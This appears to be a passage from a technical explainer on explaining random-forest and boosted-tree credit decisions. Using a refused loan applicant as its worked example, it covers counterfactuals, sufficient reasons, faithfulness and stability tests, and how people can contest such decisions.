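The refused applicant has a score of −1.3. These are the changes that matter most:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation of 60% or less | −0.1 | Refused |
| Income of €30,000 | −0.2 | Refused |
| No missed payment | +0.1 | Granted |
| Card utilisation of 60% or less and income of €30,000 | +1.0 | Granted |

Removing the missed payment is the only single change that would reverse the decision. It is also the nearest change under the costs assumed earlier, but nobody can undo a missed payment.

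The letter should still mention the missed payment. If the record is wrong, the applicant learns that correcting it would be enough to get the loan. If the record is right, the applicant can wait, because the model counts only missed payments from the past 12 months. Someone who missed a payment seven months ago would have to wait about five months.

To find something the applicant can do sooner, the lender holds the payment record constant and runs the search again. The result combines lower utilisation with a higher income. With a card limit of €5,000, the applicant would have to repay €1,000 of a €4,000 balance and earn €2,000 more a year. The letter must make clear that this route requires both changes.

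The lender should give both routes, since Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one alone. It should also avoid saying that the applicant "must" earn more. No single feature has to change, because each stays the same on one of the two routes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the sufficient kind.

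### Rules that settle the decision

A lender can also explain a refusal by stating which facts were enough to produce it. LionForests does this for random forests by combining many paths into one rule. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests*, explain how many paths can be left out. If 89 of 100 trees vote to refuse, LionForests needs to keep only 51 of their paths. As long as the applicant's values stay within the ranges on those paths, the 51 trees will still vote to refuse, and the other 49 cannot outvote them.

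The method chooses paths that together use few features. It looks for features that often occur together, groups similar paths, and then drops any surplus paths at random. Leaving out paths also widens the ranges. In a forest that detects forged banknotes, leaving out ten paths would widen one measurement's range from 0.21–0.29 to 0.15–0.4.

The loan model adds up scores instead of counting votes, but similar reasoning works. If the lender keeps the applicant's paths through trees 2 and 3 and gives tree 1 its most favourable value, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1. The lender can therefore truthfully write, "We refuse anyone who has a missed payment and earns less than €30,000, whatever their card use."

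A rule from LionForests is always true of the model, but it may include features that it doesn't need. A sufficient reason has no such surplus. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, define it as a set of features X that meets two conditions:

- every possible applicant with the same values as this one for the features in X gets the same decision
- the first condition fails if any feature is removed from X

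A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, can be used to find a set of the applicant's features that is enough to settle the decision. The formula describes the forest, fixes some of the features and requires a different decision. If the formula cannot be true, the fixed features are such a set. The search starts with all the features fixed and tries to release them one at a time.

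For our applicant, the program might release card utilisation first. With a missed payment and a low income, the score is −1.3 or −0.1 depending on utilisation, so the lender refuses either way and utilisation can stay free. Releasing the missed payment as well would allow a score of +0.1, so the program fixes it again. Releasing income would allow +1.0, so income stays fixed too. The program is left with two fixed features, the missed payment and the low income.

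If the program releases income first, it finds the other sufficient reason, a missed payment with high utilisation. The score is then either −1.3 or −0.2, and both are refusals. Neither fact is enough alone, because an applicant with a missed payment can still score +1.0 and one with high utilisation can still score +0.1. Low income and high utilisation together are not enough either, because an applicant with both scores +0.1 if there is no missed payment.

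Each sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every counterfactual, meaning every smallest set of changes that could reverse the decision. Here those sets are the missed payment alone, and utilisation together with income. Taking one feature from each gives exactly the two sufficient reasons above. These reasons also show the applicant why earning €30,000 would not help by itself, because the missed payment and high utilisation would still lead to the same decision.

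Izza and Marques-Silva proved that even checking a proposed reason for a forest's decision is D^P-complete, because this requires showing both that the features determine the decision and that none is unnecessary. But their program took less than a second on average for forests of 100 trees on 29 of 32 data sets. It was faster in 96% of cases than Anchors, a popular method that gives rules without a guarantee.

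The solver may return a long reason when a shorter one exists. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) recommends looking for reasons with the fewest features because they are clearer, but finding them requires a further search. Boosted trees need a different kind of solver because their leaves contain numbers instead of votes.

Approximate rules are also available for boosted trees. *gbt-HIPS* (2021) builds a short rule from the most informative questions on a person's paths through the trees. The rules' average precision ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across nine data sets. A lender that used such a rule in a letter would need to check whether the rule had exceptions, and say so if it did.

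### What counterfactual advice takes for granted

An exact search finds the smallest change according to how the lender weighted changes to each feature and which changes it ruled out. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that these choices are subjective and that lenders cannot take them from the training data.

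They point out that $5,000 of income might count as equivalent to a year in a job under one lender's data, and $10,000 under a competitor's. Likewise, if another lender's customers varied more, with deviations of 25 percentage points for utilisation and €20,000 for income, the distance for our applicant's combined change would be 20/25 + 2,000/20,000 = 0.9. That would make it nearer than removing the missed payment, although the model and the applicant are the same. The applicant cares about effort, which also varies between people. Someone with savings can repay €1,000 tomorrow, while someone else may need a year.

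A single action can also change several features. A person can raise their income by changing jobs, but if the model includes length of employment, the move may lower the score. Waiting for a pay rise improves both features. The lender can add a constraint linking them, but only if it has thought of the connection. Some actions also change a feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. Our applicant could lower card utilisation by getting a higher limit, without repaying anything.

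Wachter and colleagues deliberately treated the features as independent, arguing that this is reasonable for finding errors in the data and that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build. Their argument works well for an applicant checking a file, because correcting a wrongly recorded payment does not change the person's income. It is much weaker for recourse, where one action often changes several features.

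Advice about credit can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one just to build up length of employment. A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew more about applicants' families, health and plans, but Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting this information would itself intrude on their autonomy. Offering several ways to qualify lets applicants choose for themselves, but it also discloses more of the model.

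Moving towards the target does not always help. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshot the target could end up worse off. Monotonic constraints prevent this. Loans also come at different interest rates, so a lender could tell applicants how to qualify for an expensive loan without telling them how to get a cheap one, and it has a financial reason to do so.

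Finally, the model may change while the applicant is following the advice. If our lender retrains its trees and the utilisation threshold falls to 50%, an applicant who has worked down to 60% will get another refusal. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender would have to honour even if it had since changed its model. None of the laws described earlier expressly requires this. An open-ended promise could be costly if the economy worsened and more borrowers defaulted, but a lender could limit it in time:

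> According to our records, you missed a payment last November. It will stop counting against you this November. If nothing else has changed by then, your score will be just above our minimum. You could qualify sooner if you both use no more than 60% of your card limit and earn at least €30,000 a year. We will apply these conditions to any application we receive from you before 31 December, as long as you miss no more payments.

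## Checking whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation program always produces an output, and a false reason can look just like a true one in a letter. A lender therefore has to check its reasons before sending them. It should first check that they are true, because testing whether applicants understand a false reason is pointless.

| Check | How to run it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
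| Is the explanation faithful to the model? | Alter the applicant's data to match the explanation and score the result with the real model | The score or decision does not change as predicted |
| Is it stable? | Repeat the calculation, retrain the model and compare near-identical applicants | The reasons change although the data and score hardly do |
| Do methods agree? | Run a second method that answers the same question | The two methods give different main reasons |
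| Can the recipient use it? | Give people the letter and ask them questions that have right answers | People think they understand but answer wrongly, or miss an error in their own record |

### Faithfulness to the model

A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model treated a particular person, whether or not the model was right about that person.

The lender can test some statements directly. To check "Without the missed payment, we would have granted the loan", it removes the missed payment from the applicant's record, runs the model again and gets +0.1, an approval. To check "We refuse anyone who has a missed payment and earns less than €30,000, whatever their card use", it tries the full range of card use and gets −1.3 or −0.1, both refusals. A computer can do this quickly even with 500 trees, so the lender can check every letter.

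Feature attributions are harder to test. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess worked with the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab to evaluate commercial tools that American lenders could use for adverse action notices. Seven technology companies analysed the same credit models, including one built with XGBoost. Four also supplied their own models, including a random forest. The data were American credit records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers assessed whether each tool found features related to the model's predictions, whether different tools found the same features, and whether the results helped people with practical tasks. Some tools found relevant information, but none was best at every task. The results apply to the products as they were in 2023, so a lender would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

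It would also have to choose a test, and tests can disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One of these measures, comprehensiveness, is how far the score moves when the features that an explanation names are removed, and a larger move is better. Another, sufficiency, is how far the score ends up from the original when only those features are kept, so a smaller distance is better.

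The loan model shows how they can conflict. Removing a feature means replacing its value with the reference applicant's. That applicant has used 30% of the card limit, has no missed payments, earns €40,000 and scores 1.8.

| Feature named | Score without that feature | Score with only that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | +0.1, a move of 1.4 | +1.0, a distance of 2.3 from −1.3 |
| Card utilisation | −0.1, a move of 1.2 | +0.6, a distance of 1.9 from −1.3 |

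The missed payment is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and heavy card use is the better one by sufficiency. Both results are correct because a missed payment lowers the score by 1.4 points when income is low but by only 0.8 when income is high, while heavy card use always lowers it by 1.2.

The third measure, infidelity, tests the attribution figures themselves. It adds up the figures for the replaced features, compares the total with the actual change in the score, and averages the squared differences over many replacements. The missed payment has a Shapley value of −1.1, which is an average over all orders. Removing the missed payment raises the score by 1.4 rather than 1.1, so the squared difference is 0.09.

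Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring faithfulness in general doesn't settle these choices, and that they have to be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons for adverse action notices, and concluded that the setting justified only some of its choices. A lender can apply the same idea by matching the test to each sentence in the notice, using comprehensiveness for a sentence about what would have happened without a feature and sufficiency for one about which facts were enough for the decision.

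The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, has in effect asked for the first kind of information. Bauer and colleagues report that it ordered a credit bureau to disclose what the score would have been without each item of data. With the same reference applicant, our applicant would receive three scores: −0.1 without the card use, +0.1 without the missed payment and −0.2 without the low income. Each score is easy to verify, but the three changes total 3.7, more than the whole gap of 3.1, because they count the joint effect of the missed payment and low income twice.

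Bauer and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind often need past customers' data for comparison, while the GDPR restricts the use of data for a new purpose. The Bayreuth court did not discuss this conflict, but its order makes little sense unless such calculations are lawful.

### Stability

Exact TreeSHAP should give the same figures every time it runs on the same model, applicant and reference group. If the figures change, the program may be drawing a new reference sample each time.

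Other methods can explain the same decision differently each time they run, because they rely on random sampling. LIME, for example, generates many artificial applicants similar to the real one, scores them with the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on unchanged cases and did the same with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any kind of model. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

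Patel then grouped ages into bands without changing the classifier. Across six test conditions, the predicted class changed for 0.8–5.8% of people, but 45–94% had a large change in their SHAP values while their class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed. A notice that lists the leading features is therefore less affected than a letter that quotes a SHAP value for age.

Retraining is harder to judge, because the reasons for a new model's decisions may really be different. Suppose retraining changes the leaf for heavy card use from −0.8 to −0.65. Our applicant now scores −1.15, still well below the cut-off. But the figure for card utilisation changes from −1.2 to −1.05, so the missed payment, at −1.1, becomes the main reason. Two identical applicants, one assessed before retraining and one after, would get the same decision with the reasons in a different order. In Sudjianto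 and Burakov's simulation, even a change of boosting program seldom altered the main reason when the reference applicants were fixed. If routine retraining often alters it, the lender is probably ranking reasons that are nearly tied, and could present them as equally important where the law allows.

Explanations given to similar applicants should be compared alongside their scores. For example, two people have each missed a payment and earn €32,000. One has used 61% of the card limit and scores −0.2, while the other has used 60% and scores +1.0. Their explanations should differ sharply because the model treats them differently. The explanation method is at fault only if the reasons change sharply between applicants with similar scores.

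### Agreement between methods

SHAP and LIME often pick similar features but rank them differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the two methods on a combined credit-risk model. Eight features were in both methods' top ten, and the methods ranked 20 of the 28 possible pairs of those features in the same order, which could easily be chance. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. These rankings were for the model as a whole. A similar difference in the rankings for one person's score would matter most under the American rule that key factors must be listed in order of their effect.

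Even two methods based on Shapley values can differ. On another set of credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP and LIME both assigned opposite effects to young age and several older age groups. KernelSHAP gave the same result for the youngest people but showed almost no effect of age for the rest. Support was firmer for effects of the loan's length and size. A lender with this result should be wary of telling a 50-year-old that age counted for or against them.

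Comparing two explanation methods does not show whether either is right, even when they agree. With a tree ensemble, the lender does not need to rely on agreement between methods, because TreeSHAP can calculate Shapley values exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the interventional version of these values by default. It suggests also discussing a version that accounts for correlations between features when they reflect a real link, such as one column being a function of another.

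The lender should also check that the methods answer the same question, because an attribution and a counterfactual can both be correct and still put different features first, as they do for our applicant.

Several explanations can fit the same score, so a provider can choose or shape explanations in its own favour. Bauer and colleagues therefore propose that a trusted intermediary between scoring companies and consumers produce the explanations.

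### Whether recipients understand the letter

People can find a letter clear and still misunderstand it, so a lender learns little about their understanding by asking whether they are satisfied. Doctors in the blood-ordering study liked and trusted advice more when it came with explanations, but the study could not show that they made better decisions. According to Bauer and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether explanation tools help people work with AI.

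Researchers rarely test explanation methods on people. *The explanation dialogues* cites a 2021 survey in which only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested on users, and a 2023 survey in which the figure for explanation methods in general was about 20%.

A lender can run its own experiment. It could randomly give volunteers the full letter, a list of SHAP figures or a letter of general phrases, and ask how satisfied they are and how much they trust the decision. It would then ask questions like these about our applicant:

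| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Would using only 50% of the card limit have been enough? | No, the score would have been −0.1 |
| Would an income of €30,000 have been enough by itself? | No, the score would have been −0.2 |
| What should you do if you have never missed a payment? | Ask the lender to correct the record, because the score would then be +0.1 |

Readers of the SHAP list may well get the first question wrong, because card utilisation has the largest figure in it. If one version of the letter raises satisfaction but not the number of right answers, it reassures people without informing them. The lender could also put a false entry in half of the volunteers' files and count how many notice it. This would test whether the letter helps people challenge a decision, which measuring trust or satisfaction would not do.

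### What legal experts found missing

*The explanation dialogues* approached about 30 experts on data protection and automated decisions, and collected nine completed questionnaires and six interviews. The experts imagined themselves as the in-house legal adviser of a bank whose random forest had refused a customer credit. The forest was right about 81.5% of the time. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision.

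| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart for the whole model | 9 | Nothing about the customer's own case, and no help in building an argument |
| SHAP chart for the customer | 8 | A confusing chart where plain text would have been clearer, and too little about individual features |
| DiCE, which gives several counterfactuals | 6 | No account of how it chose them, and little help in checking for discrimination |
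| LORE, which gives one rule for the decision and another for the opposite result | 4 | Unclear what would happen if other circumstances changed too |

A small majority thought that DiCE's output would help a customer contest the decision. Opinions on LORE ranged from not at all helpful to very helpful. Several experts wanted text alongside the charts. Two interviewees stressed that the bank should justify its decision as well as explain how the model reached it, which is close to what Górski wants.

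The experts considered a correct refusal and a mistaken one, and gave nearly the same answers for both. One expert said they would need the same information in either case. This is reasonable because the same model produces both kinds of refusal, and a description of how it works can be equally accurate for each.

A study of nine people can identify problems but not measure how common they are. The experts also judged nearly raw software output, which one called an intermediate stage before a final product. A lender that turns the figures into a plain letter should avoid some of these complaints, but it would still have to add the reasons behind the rules.

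### Scoring methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. For Article 86, the researchers treat two aspects of faithfulness, stability and brevity as mandatory, and give resistance to manipulation half weight. They divide the ratings by five, average them within three groups and then average the groups. SHAP gets 0.8 for robustness, 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.6 for brevity:

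(0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

That is the highest total, followed by 0.68 for Anchors and 0.67 for RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to help build a set of rules. Applying the formula to the published ratings gives 0.67 for DiCE and 0.40 for LIME. The lowest possible total is 0.2, because even the worst rating counts as one out of five.

Averaging the ratings lets a strength make up for a serious fault. Anchors ranks second despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory. Its rules can change from one run to the next, but its average is higher because they are short. A short reason doesn't help an applicant if it is unreliable, so requiring a minimum rating for each mandatory property would be safer.

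The researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. But that test did not vary the ratings, which rest on judgement. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. They do not present the totals as proof of compliance. SHAP's top rating for faithfulness assumes exact values, so it supports TreeSHAP more strongly than it supports a method that estimates them.

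### Why a true explanation may not reverse a decision

An explanation can pass all these checks and still give the applicant no reason to demand a different decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain why by separating three decisions about the same person:

- the decision the lender would make if it knew whether the person would repay
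- the decision that the person's true features justify, which is to grant the loan if P(repays | features) > τ, where τ is the lowest chance of repayment the lender accepts
- the decision the lender actually makes from its model's estimate and the data on file

The applicant has a strong case if the actual decision differs from either of the others. Common explanations do not establish this, even when people combine them with sensible rules of thumb, such as the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. The two applicants who had used 60% and 61% of their card limits got different decisions. If the rule applies to them, the counterfactual shows that one of those decisions is wrong, but the error could be the approval rather than the refusal.

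LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose its weights imply that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chance of approval. If that makes no sense, the model's estimate is probably wrong for some similar applicant, but perhaps not by enough to change anyone's decision. Rules from Anchors can likewise conflict with a sound reason for granting a loan without showing which applicant's decision is wrong.

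Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. The simplest is evidence that the decision was based on wrong data. If the lender trusts its model and the correct data would lead to a different decision, the lender has no good reason to keep the original decision.

Predictive multiplicity is another. This occurs when equally good models give the same person different decisions. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other. Of these, 70 refuse the applicant and 30 grant the loan. If the right decision is to grant it, 70 models are wrong, and if the right decision is to refuse, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least this chance of being wrong about the applicant:

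min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

The calculation assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. The minimum cannot exceed 0.5, so it cannot by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

The third kind is evidence that the model did not use. Our lender's model does not use savings, so an applicant with enough savings to repay the whole loan could reasonably ask the lender to consider them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, if the estimates are accurate, using more evidence does not make wrong decisions more frequent on average. This holds for a lender that accepts anyone more likely than not to repay. With a stricter cut-off, more evidence should lower the total cost of mistakes, but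 it could increase their number, because the lender may turn away more people who would have repaid.

They think the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three. Their argument is good for wrong data, because people can see what data the controller holds about them, and for ignored evidence, because Article 22 lets them express their view. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender did not apply the other 99 models.

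### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the person can get enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence is not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, a 30% chance of error could be very useful to an applicant.

They are still pessimistic about counterfactual explanations as lenders and employers normally provide them. Many counterfactuals can be true at once, and the one provided may not be the one the person needs. A rejected job candidate who suspects discrimination might want to know whether a different race or sex would have changed the result. Changing both might matter even if changing either one alone would not, so the candidate needs three answers, or 31 if there are five such characteristics.

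Some people also need expert knowledge to recognise a useful answer. In one example, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, but would not have done so if the patient ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is plausible. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The counterfactual helps only if someone connects that diagnosis to the patient's iron levels. Freiesleben and colleagues would call the thalassaemia diagnosis ignored evidence.

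Huang and Grote propose letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the system. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to test alternative inputs, mainly to show that corrected data would change the result. The case worker is Huang and Grote's main addition, and probably the most expensive part of their proposal.

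The limit on questions protects personal data and business secrets. If someone kept the missed payment on file and income at €30,000, they could find our lender's card threshold to the nearest percentage point in seven questions by halving the range each time. A few questions about a 500-tree model would reveal a much smaller share of it, but a lender that answered every question from every applicant might eventually disclose most of the model.

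### A missed payment that belongs to someone else

Suppose the credit bureau has confused our applicant with another person of the same name, and the missed payment is not the applicant's. Once the applicant proves this, the lender corrects the record and runs the model again. The score rises to +0.1, which is enough for the loan. To object, the lender would have to doubt the same model it used to refuse the loan.

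The original explanation was faithful, because the model did lower the score for a missed payment. But the record of that payment was wrong, and no test of the explanation against the model could have revealed the error. Only the applicant could notice the error, and only if the letter mentioned the missed payment. A letter that advised the applicant to use no more than 60% of the card limit and earn at least €30,000 would have been true, stable and easy to follow, but the mistake would have stayed on file.

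Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but the bank might send one about something else. They conclude that the bank should simply ask people to confirm their records. Our lender could do this before each decision by showing applicants the three facts it will use. If it does not, a single query to the model would show the applicant that the disputed payment decided the outcome.

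Predictive multiplicity would not have helped the applicant at first, because the original score of −1.3 was far below the cut-off. The additive version of the loan model, which has no interaction between missed payments and income, also scores the original application below the cut-off. Multiplicity matters more after the correction, when the applicant only just passes at +0.1 but the additive model's score is −0.05, which means refusal. If the lender had used the additive model, correcting the record would not have been enough. The applicant could have pointed to the disagreement between the models, assuming they were equally accurate, and asked a loan officer to consider other evidence, such as savings.
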